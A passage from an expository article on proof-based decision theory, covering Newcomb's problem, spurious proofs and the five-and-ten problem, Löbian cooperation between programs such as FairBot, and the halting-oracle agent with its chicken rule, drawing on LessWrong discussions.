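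Let the second box hold 1,000,000 if P() returns 1, and nothing if it returns 2 or runs forever. (U is then a definition, not a program that always finishes.) The agent should take one box if T() stops and both if it doesn't. Choosing correctly for every T() would require solving the halting problem, which no program can do. If the proof-search agent cannot settle within its bound whether T() stops, it can still prove that taking both boxes yields 1,000, because P() then returns 2 or runs forever. For one box, it can prove only that the outcome is 1,000,000 or 0, which is not a moral argument, so it takes both boxes. If T() does stop after a very long time, the agent gets 1,000 when taking one box would have yielded 1,000,000.

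If P() and A() both halt with the same output, S can prove that they are equal by tracing both runs. A true equality that S cannot prove therefore needs a predictor that is not defined as an ordinary halting program. For example, let P be the agent's action if S is consistent, and the other action if it isn't. If S is consistent, this predictor is always right. But S proves that P = A() is equivalent to S's consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S doesn't prove P = A(). The agent can then derive only that U is 1,000,000 or 0 if A() = 1, and that U is 1,000 or 1,001,000 if A() = 2. It finds no intended proof for either action and returns its default. A stronger system that proves the consistency of S would also prove P = A(), but one can define a similar predictor for that system.

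More often the lemma has a proof that is simply too long. Choose a number M large enough for a proof that traces the agent's whole run, which makes M far larger than the agent's own bound N. Now consider two predictors:

- P1() returns 1 if S proves A() = 1 in at most M symbols, and otherwise returns 2.
- P2() returns 2 if S proves A() = 2 in at most M symbols, and otherwise returns 1.

If S is consistent, both are perfectly accurate about an agent that takes either one box or two. The trace provides a proof of the action the agent takes, and consistency rules out a proof of the other action.

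With P1(), the agent can prove that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, because a trace of its run would prove that A() = 1, making P1() = 1. To find the payoff of A() = 2, it would have to show that S has no proof of A() = 1 within M symbols, which it cannot do within N symbols. Its only moral argument is therefore for one-boxing, so it takes one box and gets 1,000,000. With P2(), only the argument for two-boxing works, because a trace would prove that A() = 2, making P2() = 2 and U() = 1,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictors are equally accurate, but in each case the agent can prove a different half of the equivalence between its action and the prediction.

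A predictor that runs the agent's own search with a bound of 10N causes similar trouble. To prove that the longer search gives the same answer, the agent would have to show that the extra strings contain no proof of a higher utility, which again requires the consistency of S.

*Identity and quining in UDT* raises the opposite worry, that the agent recognizes itself too readily. In the post's "anti-Newcomb problem", the predictor ignores the player and simulates an updateless agent in the player's place. An updateless player recognizes the simulation as its copy, takes one box and gets 1,000,000. A player with a different program can take both boxes and get 1,001,000. The post concludes that an agent should identify itself by its origin (the programmer or program that wrote it), not by its source code alone. Commenters replied that one can construct a similar problem against any algorithm.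 Only someone choosing which program will play can get the extra 1,000, and the updateless player itself does best by taking one box, since taking both would leave it with 1,000.

### Marking copies with a little randomness

Another reader of the halting-oracle post suggested giving the agent a very small probability of acting at random. Every action would then have some chance of occurring, and conditional probabilities could replace implications. Slepnev replied that the copies' random choices would have to be correlated, which he thought unrealistic for a prisoner's dilemma.

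Suppose each call to A() in the original Newcomb program has a small, independent chance of being replaced by a coin toss between 1 and 2. The player's action then carries no information about the prediction, so taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one, as it does for a causal agent. The result changes only if a single coin toss replaces both calls. The action and the prediction then always match, so taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000.

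But to replace the calls together, one must already know that they go to copies. In Nesov's variant, one of them goes to P(), and nothing marks P() as a copy. The reader answered that the randomness was only an aid in proofs and could be defined in any convenient way, but admitted that the proofs fail unless one can verify that the two routines are the same. Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter gave up a related plan to replace A with an equivalent program that S cannot understand, writing that if we can find all instances of A in the world, "we've already solved the problem".

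*Predictable Exploration* makes a related point about agents that occasionally try a random action to learn its consequences. They learn what happens when they take the action unpredictably, but the payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on what a predictor expects. In *Cached correlated randomization*, the agent generates a long sequence of random numbers in advance so that its copies can share them later. This helps copies that inherit the sequence, but not a predictor that someone else wrote from scratch.

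### Cooperation between programs that are not copies

Two programs can also have provably equal outputs when neither is a rewritten version of the other. *AI cooperation in practice*, which Slepnev posted as Cousin it, considers two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma with access to each other's source code. Slepnev's example was a human-made AI that meets "an extraterrestrial crystalloid AI". Each program searches for a proof that both return the same value, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The programs may use different proof systems and limits on proof length.

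The programs respond to a proof that the moves are equal because responding to equality itself is sometimes impossible. A player that cooperated exactly when both moves were the same would have no consistent move against a program that always defects, since cooperating would make the moves differ and defecting would make them equal. A proof-searching player finds no proof of equality and defects, even though the moves are then equal.

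In the proof on Cousin it's wiki page that Slepnev's two programs cooperate, a sentence S counts as proved (□S) only if both programs can prove it. Let Q be "both return the same value". If both prove Q, both cooperate, so Q is true. Each program can verify this by reading the two source codes, so both can prove □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, both then prove Q and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues give a similar proof for two different implementations of FairBot, the program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let C₁ be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second", and C₂ the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

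1. The code of the two programs gives S ⊢ □C₂ → C₁ and S ⊢ □C₁ → C₂.
2. A proof of "C₁ and C₂" yields a proof of each part, so S ⊢ □(C₁ ∧ C₂) → (□C₁ ∧ □C₂).
3. Together these give S ⊢ □(C₁ ∧ C₂) → (C₁ ∧ C₂).
4. By Löb's theorem, S ⊢ C₁ ∧ C₂.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The proof does not compare their source codes. The programs can also search in different formal systems, as long as each system proves everything that S proves, because a theorem of S is then a theorem of both systems. The two systems may even contradict each other. A FairBot that searches in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that searches in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

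Earlier solutions relied on comparing texts. CliqueBot, as Barasz and colleagues call it, cooperates only with an opponent whose source code is identical to its own, so two CliqueBots that encode formulas differently defect against each other. A looser comparison is easy to exploit, because a program can contain the required text and still defect. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many entries cooperated with any program that contained a certain string promising cooperation. He thinks such tricks could still be better than nothing when there is little time to analyze the opponent.

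Slepnev wanted to say exactly how much two programs may differ and still cooperate. His draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* defines a set of programs, Coop(N), by two conditions. First, a program in the set cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. Second, a formal theory T proves, in at most N symbols, that the program cooperates with any opponent for which T has a sufficiently short proof that both make the same move. Any two programs in Coop(N) cooperate with each other, and neither player could do better by submitting another program. The set includes programs with slightly higher search limits or stronger theories. The draft states the version of Löb's theorem it needs for proofs of bounded length, but does not prove the theorem.

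Löbian cooperation, as Slepnev called it, can also fail because of a true sentence that has no proof. Let W cooperate exactly when PA is consistent and PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Since PA is consistent, W, like FairBot, cooperates whenever PA proves that its opponent does. But PA cannot prove that W cooperates with any opponent, because that would imply that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. So FairBot, which searches for proofs in PA, defects against W. PA then has no proof that FairBot cooperates, so W defects too. W also defects against itself. It is the simplest of the programs that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBots, and the others depend on stronger consistency assumptions. Barasz and colleagues study a class of programs, including FairBot, that act only on what they can prove about how their opponents behave. Any program in this class that defects against an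 unconditional defector fails to cooperate with WaitFairBots that depend on strong enough assumptions.

Programs can also use simulation instead of proof search. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and responds to the simulated move, so a chain of simulations eventually ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes such programs as more practical than proof search. Like FairBot, they treat opponents that act the same in the same way. Oesterheld's original program does not generally work with three or more players, and the paper generalizes it, both with and without a shared source of randomness.

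### How Löbian cooperation differs from recognizing a copy

A FairBot and an agent that recognizes a copy of itself both rely on a theorem that they can prove without running the other program. Different variable names or a different programming language don't prevent either from doing this. Barasz and colleagues prove more generally that, for any program in the class they study, if PA proves that two opponents behave alike against everyone, the program makes the same move against both.

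Programs that cooperate through Löb's theorem need not be equivalent. Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, even though FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and PrudentBot defects against it.

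The theorems also differ in content. P() = A() would hold for a rewritten copy whatever the agent did, so it does not determine the agent's action, whereas C₁ ∧ C₂ specifies what both programs will do. FairBot can therefore prove its own action before it acts, but the proof-search agent cannot. Such a proof is harmless to FairBot because FairBot does not evaluate what would happen if it defected.

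Suppose the proof-search agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 3. Using the lemma that both players make the same move, the agent proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. If mutual defection gave each player 4, the same agent would defect. FairBot would still cooperate with its copy, because its programmer wrote it to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. It also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, although defecting would get it 3 instead of 2.

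## Spurious proofs: valid theorems that lead to bad actions

FairBot responds to a single theorem its programmer chose, whereas the proof-search agent responds to whichever moral arguments it finds. S proves many moral arguments that have nothing to do with how the world program works. The 2010 agent avoids harm from these by checking every proof within its bound before it acts. An agent that stops sooner, or lets another program supply its proofs, can do badly by acting on a valid proof.

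In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (March 2012), Slepnev calls such proofs "spurious" and contrasts them with "intended" proofs, which go through the world program without ever deriving which action the agent takes or avoids. A spurious proof is also valid, but it works only because the agent does not take the action in question, or because the agent's response to the proof makes its conclusion true.

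The same theorem can have both a spurious proof and an intended one. For example, if S proves A() ≠ 2 in Newcomb's problem, then A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 has both. An agent that found only the spurious proof would not be harmed, because 1,000 happens to be the correct utility for action 2.

### Stopping early in Newcomb's problem

Consider an agent that searches only until it has one moral argument for each action, and then takes the action with the higher utility. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem it first finds these two:

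- A() = 1 → U() = 0
- A() = 2 → U() = 1,000

The agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000, missing out on 999,000. Both theorems that S proved are still true. The theorem about two boxes is true because the agent took both and got 1,000, and the theorem about one box is true because A() does not return 1.

A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* described a similar pair, with 5 in place of 0, and pointed out that Slepnev's argument guarantees the 1,000 but doesn't guarantee that taking one box would have yielded 5.

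It is not obvious that an agent would find the theorem about one box so early. A trace of the agent's run would prove A() ≠ 1, but the search ends before reaching that proof. The agent can be misled only by a shorter proof that predicts the action without following the run, and Löb's theorem can provide one.

### The five-and-ten problem

The simplest setting for this is a choice between 5 and 10:

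```
def U():
    return 5 if A() == 1 else 10
```

LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives an informal argument for the wrong choice. The agent supposes that it takes the 5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it concludes that 5 is more than 10 and takes the 5.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives a formal counterpart. Suppose S proves that the agent takes the 5. Then S also proves A() ≠ 2, and therefore A() = 2 → U() = 0. If the agent finds this theorem together with A() = 1 → U() = 5, it takes the 5. So the agent takes the 5 if S proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem S does prove it.

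Benson-Tilsen marks two steps here that go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds that proof". These steps do not hold for every agent. If they did, the same reasoning would also show that the agent takes the 10, and S would be inconsistent. They hold only if S can prove enough about the order in which the agent searches.

The order is simple with a provability oracle, which determines in one step whether S proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent checks the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one for which S proves the moral argument. It then takes the action with the higher recorded utility. Suppose the order starts with 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2.

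1. S proves A() = 1 → U() = 5 from the world program, so the agent records 5 for action 1.
2. Suppose S proves A() ≠ 2. Then S also proves A() = 2 → U() = 0, and the agent records 0 for action 2.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 1, so A() ≠ 2.
4. S can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives S ⊢ □(A() ≠ 2) → A() ≠ 2.
5. By Löb's theorem, S ⊢ A() ≠ 2.

The supposition in step 2 is therefore correct, and the agent takes the 5. If it had checked 10 before 0, it would have recorded 10 for action 2 and taken the 10. The world program is the same in both cases, and nobody has tampered with the agent's proofs. The chicken rule would block the derivation. It makes the agent take any action that S proves it will not take, so a proof of A() ≠ 2 would make the agent return 2.

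### A searcher that accepts only one conclusion

Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for these agents. Nesov and another LessWrong user, orthonormal, asked for a formal example, which Slepnev gave in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The example separates the agent from its proof search. A program Q() supplies a proof P, and the agent program A checks P and acts on it if it is valid.

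```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    if P is a valid proof in S, for some a and u, of
       "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    else:
        choose in some other way
```

The quoted sentence combines an ordinary moral argument for a with the claim that no other action yields a higher utility. A single proof is therefore enough to recommend an action, and the agent does not have to compare several proofs.

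Slepnev's first draft had the agent check for a sentence about A(P). This could not work, because the proof P would have to contain a sentence that contains P. The expression Q() solves this problem by referring to the proof through the program that produces it.

Let X be the sentence that recommends action 1:

A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5.

Q() goes through all proofs in S until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof. X mentions Q() and the code of Q() mentions X, which is possible by quining. The bad action now follows by Löb's theorem:

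1. Suppose S proves X. Then Q() eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
2. A receives a valid proof of a sentence of the required form, with a = 1 and u = 5, so it returns 1.
3. U() therefore returns 5.
4. This makes X true. The agent takes action 1 and gets 5, as the moral argument requires, and the other part of X holds because its premise, A(Q()) ≠ 1, is false.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the three programs and do not assume that S is consistent. S can carry them out, so S ⊢ □X → X.
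6. By Löb's theorem, S ⊢ X.
7. Q() therefore does find a proof of X, A returns 1, and U() returns 5 instead of 10.

A reader wondered whether this meant S was unsound, but withdrew the comment. All the theorems are true. In this world, X amounts to a prediction that the agent takes action 1. Any other action yields 10, so the claim that other actions yield at most 5 can be true only if the agent takes none of them.

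There is also an intended proof that action 2 yields 10 and no other action yields more, which is the sentence that recommends action 2. This proof follows from the world program in a few lines, and A would act on it. But Q() never returns it, because Q() searches for something else.

In the comments, Nesov argued that Q() is dangerous because it ignores natural proofs and accepts only a spurious one, and the agent then acts on what it finds. The provability of X therefore provably implies X, so S proves X by Löb's theorem. Step 1 fails with an ordinary search, which accepts the first argument it finds. Even if S proves X, such a search may return the proof for action 2 before it reaches X. Nesov called the difference a bit of "motivated skepticism", and warned that a searcher like Q() "can argue you into doing anything at all".

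Nesov's *Consequentialist Formal Systems* (May 2012) explains why the agent's own goals don't protect it from spurious proofs. If the agent takes a bad action for any reason, the sentence recommending that action becomes true, because it correctly states the action's outcome and its claims about other actions are vacuously true when the agent doesn't take them. The agent's decision rule then justifies the choice. An enemy who supplies valid proofs, or a faulty inference system inside the agent, can therefore lead it to any action.

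The searcher in the example would take exponential time, and Slepnev wondered whether a program could write out the self-referential proof directly. He had tried to construct one and failed. In reply, gRR sketched a Q() whose output has three parts: a proof that X is true if the output of Q() is a valid proof of X, a proof that this output is valid, and then X itself.

### How the spurious proof can be the shorter one

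Nobody would install Q() on purpose, but Slepnev warned that a badly behaved searcher could arise by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long and complicated computation before it returns 10. The intended proof for action 2 has to follow this computation, so it becomes long too. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because once it derives that the agent takes action 1, it doesn't need to evaluate the other branch.

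Suppose the designer of a proof searcher tries to save time by having it start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. The searcher then begins with action 1, and as long as it accepts only arguments for action 1, it behaves like Q(). Making it faster or giving it more time does not help, because it stops at the spurious proof.

Slepnev added that if the long computation returns 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the right choice, but the same agent may take it because of the same kind of spurious proof. A good result therefore doesn't show that the agent had a good reason for its action.

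### Attempts to mislead an ordinary search

In Slepnev's example, the proof searcher causes the failure. Orthonormal asked whether the world program could cause it instead. Suppose A() goes through all proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that recommends any action, in the two-part form above. Orthonormal wanted to know whether someone could write a world program that guarantees a spurious proof comes first, and asked the same about an agent with a halting oracle. Slepnev did not know the answer to either question.

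gRR then made several attempts. In all of them, U() itself searches for proofs up to a large length N, and its payoffs depend on what it finds. Let X now stand for "A() = 1 → U() = 5, and A() ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5".

An early version searched for a proof of X. If it found one, it returned 5 for action 1 and still returned 10 for action 2. The hope was that X would have a proof whose length did not depend on N, while any proof in favor of action 2 would be longer than N. Slepnev objected that Löb's theorem did not apply. The theorem requires S to prove □X → X, but even if X has a proof, A() might find a different recommendation first and act on it. Programs that cooperate through Löb's theorem avoid this problem because each searches for a proof of only one sentence.

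To eliminate the rivals, gRR designed the world program to falsify them. If U() finds a proof that action a yields u and that no other action yields more, it returns u − 1 for a and u + 1 for any other action, which makes the recommendation false. If it finds X first, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 otherwise. A sound system therefore has no short proof of any rival. But this argument cannot be carried out in S, because S cannot prove that it is sound or even consistent.

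The reply was to split the argument into two cases. If S is consistent, □X → X holds. If S is inconsistent, it proves everything, including □X → X. Slepnev agreed that this establishes

(□X → X) or □(□X → X),

but Löb's theorem needs S to prove □X → X on its own. Slepnev thought that the proof was missing "a compelling internal idea" and that manipulating symbols would not repair it.

Next, gRR had U() finish searching for X before looking for any rivals. If U() finds X, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else. This makes □X → X easy to prove, at least for proofs within N, and S does prove X. But the proof no longer depends on the agent. Whatever program plays, U() finds X and returns 0 for action 2, so the branch that returns 10 never runs. gRR noticed that an agent in this world is therefore right to take action 1.

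### The eleven-step version

The last attempt gives the world program a stronger formal system than the agent. A() searches for recommendations in PA, while U() searches in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent:

```
def U():
    if PA + "PA is consistent" proves "A() = 1" within N symbols:
        return 5 if A() == 1 else 0
    return 10 if A() == 2 else 0
```

The idea is to show in the stronger system that a proof of A() = 1 leads to A() = 1, and then apply Löb's theorem. If U() finds a proof of A() = 1, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for any other action. A recommendation of action 1 is then true. If it follows that every recommendation of another action is false, and PA is consistent, A() should find only recommendations of action 1 and follow one of them.

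The derivation has eleven steps, and the second was supposed to rule out the other recommendations. It goes from Y to the negation of Z, where:

- Y is "for some u, A() = 1 → U() = u, and A() ≠ 1 → U() < u";
- Z is "for some a other than 1 and some u, A() = a → U() = u, and A() ≠ a → U() ≤ u".

According to gRR, this follows from the definitions. Slepnev did not see why, and gave a case in which both sentences are true. Let A() be 2 and U() be 0. Then Z holds with a = 2 and u = 0, and Y holds with u = 1, because A() = 1 is false and 0 is less than 1. He asked whether the step relied on special features of gRR's two programs.

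Special features cannot save it, because Y and Z are both true whatever the programs return. Let v be the actual utility.

| | If A() returns 1 | If A() returns another action |
|---|---|---|
| Y holds with | u = v | u = v + 1 |
| Z holds with | a = 2, u = v | a = A(), u = v |

In each case, either the chosen action is the one named in the sentence and yields exactly u, or the moral argument has a false premise and u is high enough for the rest. So "Y implies not Z" is false in every world where both programs return a value, and a sound system cannot prove it. The later steps, including the one to which gRR applies Löb's theorem, depend on this implication.

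The mistake is to read material implications as statements about what each action would bring about, which would exclude each other. For the derivation to work, gRR would have needed to show which recommendations PA can prove and in what order A() finds them.

The attempts show neither that A() takes the wrong action nor that it takes the right one, so orthonormal's question about searching by length remains open. The agent that Benson-Tilsen describes is easier to mislead because it checks utilities in an order that S can reason about. The order of all proofs by length is much harder to describe within S.

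### Criteria for telling the proofs apart

An agent that could recognize spurious proofs could discard them. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that P → Q is silly if S has a proof of ¬P, or of Q, that is shorter than the shortest proof of P → Q. This seems to give the right result in the five-and-ten problem. The quickest way to prove A() = 2 → U() = 0 is to prove A() ≠ 2, while A() = 2 → U() = 10 has a short proof from the world program.

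As stated, the criterion rejects too much. If U() returns 5 whatever the agent does, the shortest proof of A() = 1 → U() = 5 is a proof of U() = 5, so a good moral argument would count as silly. Another commenter saw no harm in such arguments and wanted to exclude only arguments that refute their premise.

Slepnev's long computation causes more trouble for the criterion. With Q() supplying the proofs, S has a fairly short proof that the agent does not take action 2. If the computation in the other branch is long enough, the shortest proof of "action 2 yields 10" also relies on this refutation, so the criterion would reject the theorem that the agent needs.

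Slepnev says earlier mailing-list discussions had already considered this approach. He objected that he could maliciously change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead the criterion into "nasty Loebian traps". Any proof that an agent behaves correctly would have to rely on details of the order in which the agent goes through proofs, which nobody knew how to reason about formally.

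Nesov thought that a short proof captures part of what makes a moral argument natural. But in a comment on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, he objected that when two competing arguments have proofs of lengths L and L + 10, it is unclear in what sense the shorter is better. Slepnev's stopping rule in that post uses search limits to make the proofs of competing arguments much longer.

Scott Garrabrant later conjectured that a large difference in length would be enough: if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a genuine consequence of supposing φ. Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which one payoff depends on whether PA is consistent. The counterexample has this world and this agent:

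```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10" else 2
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. The proof works inside PA:

1. Suppose A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0. If PA were inconsistent, U() would be 0, so PA is consistent.
2. Since A() = 1, the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves A() = 1.
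3. A consistent PA does not then prove A() = 1 → U() = 0 as well. So adding the supposition in step 1 to PA does not produce a contradiction.

PA with this supposition as an extra axiom therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. So PA refutes the supposition, which means it proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.

So the agent finds no proof that action 1 yields 10, and takes action 2 for 5. PA does not prove A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0 either, because PA cannot prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Since PA does prove A() = 1 → U() = 0, Garrabrant's conjecture implies that action 1 would have yielded 0. It also implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. If the agent's search has a length limit, both implications have proofs, but the proof of the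 misleading one, A() = 1 → U() = 0, is much shorter.

Eisenstat locates the fault in step 2, which infers from the action that the search that would have caused it succeeded. The inference is valid, but it is not the way to work out an action's consequences. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed another version of the conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* returns to proof length with a generalized notion of probability, which gives definite answers about impossible worlds.

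Another criterion is that the proof not depend on the agent's code. The intended proofs in Newcomb's problem use only the world program, and the commenter who suggested the length criterion thought this might be enough to make an argument serious, though perhaps not necessary. It is not necessary, because when the predictor P() is a rewritten copy of the agent, the intended proofs rely on the lemma P() = A(). Slepnev again objected that the agent cannot simply separate itself from the rest of the world program. When a reader wanted to treat the agent's output as an unknown and leave out its source code, he similarly replied that the agent has to recognize which sentences are about A() to check a proof about A().

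A proof can be spurious even if it doesn't depend on the agent's code. Suppose the agent takes both boxes, so that P() also returns 2. By tracing P(), S can prove that the second box is empty, and therefore that A() = 1 → U() = 0. This proof doesn't use the code of A(), but it is still spurious, since the box is empty only because the agent takes both.

In *Consequentialist Formal Systems*, Nesov tried changing the theorems instead of sorting their proofs. The agent would replace A = a → U = u with □(A = a) → U = u, so that the premise is about what S proves. Proving A = 2 would then no longer make the premise about action 1 false within S, which closes the usual route to a spurious proof. To let the formal system itself make the decision, he added an axiom for every sentence T and every utility u:

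((□T → U = u) and U ≤ u) → T.

Roughly, if proving T would bring about the best possible utility, then T holds. Stuart Armstrong showed in the comments that these axioms break the system. Suppose U = u. Then U ≤ u is true, and □T → U = u is true for any T because its conclusion is true, so T follows. If S can show that U has one of finitely many values, it proves every sentence. Armstrong suggested turning the axioms into a rule of inference, which would apply only after S had proved the part before the final arrow, but he was not confident that this would work. Nesov preferred to keep the standard rules.

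## The halting-oracle agent and its rule against self-prediction

The criteria just described are meant to separate spurious proofs from intended ones when S contains both. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev and Nesov instead gave their agent a rule that prevents a sound S from refuting any of the agent's actions, so the spurious proofs that start from such a refutation don't exist.

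### Asking a halting oracle about proofs

A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines in one step whether a program will ever stop. To learn whether S proves a sentence P, the agent writes a program that searches through all proofs in S and stops if it finds a proof of P. It then asks the oracle whether this program stops. The agent uses the oracle only as a provability oracle. If it needs more than a yes or no, such as the utility that appears in a theorem, it first asks whether the search will succeed and, if so, runs the search itself.

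The world program contains the agent and may call the oracle too. One reader thought this made the definition circular, since a halting oracle has to be defined before any program can call it. Slepnev agreed that a halting oracle cannot answer every question about programs that call it. But the agent asks only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs that don't call the oracle. The programs that call it appear only in the sentences being proved. S needs some axioms about the oracle to prove these sentences, and Slepnev thought that Newcomb's problem required only the axiom that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

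An agent that returns b if S proves it returns a, and returns a otherwise, involves no paradox, although another reader expected one. If S is sound, it doesn't prove that the agent returns a, because the agent would then return b. The agent therefore returns a. That is true but not proved by S, so it doesn't contradict the oracle, which reports only what S proves.

### The three steps

With `proves` standing for a question to the oracle, the agent is:

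```
def A():
    for a in actions:
        if proves("A() ≠ a"):
            return a
    for a in actions:
        find some u such that proves("A() = a → U() = u")
        if there is no such u:
            fail
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule. Slepnev called it playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If S proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take an action that S had ruled out, and S would have proved something false. A sound S therefore contains no such proof, and the agent never applies the rule. The rule matters only because it prevents S from proving that the agent will not take a particular action.

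Nesov had formulated the rule in April 2011, for agents without an oracle: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." A few days before the December post, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle to other researchers, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much neater result in that setting. The version for agents with limited searches requires more care about which proofs fit within the limit.

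The second loop fails if S proves no utility for some action, and Slepnev said it was easy to write a world program that causes this. He said the agent should then "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". A reader suggested recording a utility of 0 for such actions instead. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the agent optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility. Such worlds often come from games with unequal payoffs, for which he had no good solution.

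### Two lemmas about Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's proof that the agent takes one box rests on two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

These are the intended proofs from the original Newcomb program. They use only the world program, so giving the agent an oracle doesn't affect them.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

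1. Suppose S also proves A() = 1 → U() = 42.
2. By Lemma 1, S proves that A() = 1 implies two different values of U(). So S proves A() ≠ 1.
3. The chicken rule therefore fires, and the agent returns an action that S proves it does not return.
4. S has then proved something false, so it is not sound.

The same argument works for action 2. So in its second loop, the agent can find only the payoffs 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two. It returns 1 and gets the million.

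The agent in the five-and-ten problem took the 5 because S proved both utilities, 0 and 10, for the other action, and the agent checked 0 first. Here the order makes no difference, because S proves only one utility for each action. This agent can accept the first theorem it finds without checking whether the proof is spurious.

A reader pointed out that the program `return 1` also solves Newcomb's problem and needs no proofs. Slepnev replied that his agent works for many world programs. For example, the argument also applies to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent with identical payoffs.

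### Why a consistent system is not enough

In the first version of the post, Slepnev concluded in step 4 that S would be inconsistent. The reader who corrected this noted that a contradiction would require S to prove both A() = 1 and A() ≠ 1. If the agent checks action 2 first, S can prove A() = 1 only by proving that the agent gets past that check. This means proving that S does not prove A() ≠ 2, so S would have proved its own consistency.

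A later exchange in the comments showed that the order of the checks matters. Let a be the first action that the agent checks.

1. From the code, S ⊢ □(A() ≠ a) → A() = a.
2. Suppose S ⊢ A() ≠ a. Then S ⊢ □(A() ≠ a), since S can verify any particular proof.
3. So S ⊢ A() = a, and S is inconsistent.

If S is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that the agent won't take the first action. Slepnev at first thought that the proof extended to the other actions. But when another commenter tried to show that S cannot prove A() ≠ b for a second action, b, they needed the stronger assumption that S remains consistent after adding the axiom that S is consistent.

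The agent can go wrong if S is consistent but unsound. For example, suppose S is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", and the agent faces Newcomb's problem and checks action 1 first.

1. S proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that S itself is. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S proves □(A() ≠ 1).
2. From the code, S proves that the rule fires at the first check. So S ⊢ A() = 1, and hence S ⊢ A() ≠ 2.
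3. In reality S is consistent, so it does not also prove A() ≠ 1, and the first check finds nothing.
4. The second check finds the proof of A() ≠ 2, and the agent takes both boxes.

The agent gets 1,000 without comparing utilities. If it had checked action 2 first, it would have taken one box, again without comparing utilities. With two actions, the proof works if S remains consistent after adding the axiom that S is consistent, which is a weaker assumption than full soundness.

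### A result that S cannot prove

By Lemma 2, S does not prove certain sentences. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so Lemma 2 implies that S is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent S cannot prove Lemma 2. This helps the agent, because if S proved Lemma 2, the rest of the argument would give a proof in S that A() = 1, and therefore that A() ≠ 2. The chicken rule would then make the agent take both boxes.

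S could always prove the 2010 agent's action by tracing its run, but the proof was too long for the agent to find. A trace of the new agent includes the oracle's answers. S can prove that a "yes" is correct, because the proof can be checked, but the agent reaches its third step only after the oracle has answered "no" to the question about each action, and S cannot prove that those answers are correct. So A() = 1 is true but not provable in S, and neither is A() = 2 → U() = 50,000,000, which is true only because its premise is false.

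Proving what the agent does requires a system stronger than S. If S is PA, Slepnev suggested ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. ZFC proves A() ≠ 2, but this does not change what the agent does, because the agent checks only for proofs in PA. One reader objected that any system that contains arithmetic and proves A() = 1 also proves A() ≠ 2. The agent would then take both boxes, so the system would have to be unsound. The reader confused the system used to study the agent with the one the agent consults. If the agent searched for proofs in ZFC instead, one could still reason about it, but only by assuming that ZFC is sound.

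### What the oracle adds

Slepnev complained that the 2010 agent's proof bound N is a "magic constant", since nothing in the world program determines what N should be. Without the bound, an agent that has no oracle may search forever or stop at a spurious proof. The oracle lets the agent take all of S's theorems into account and still finish.

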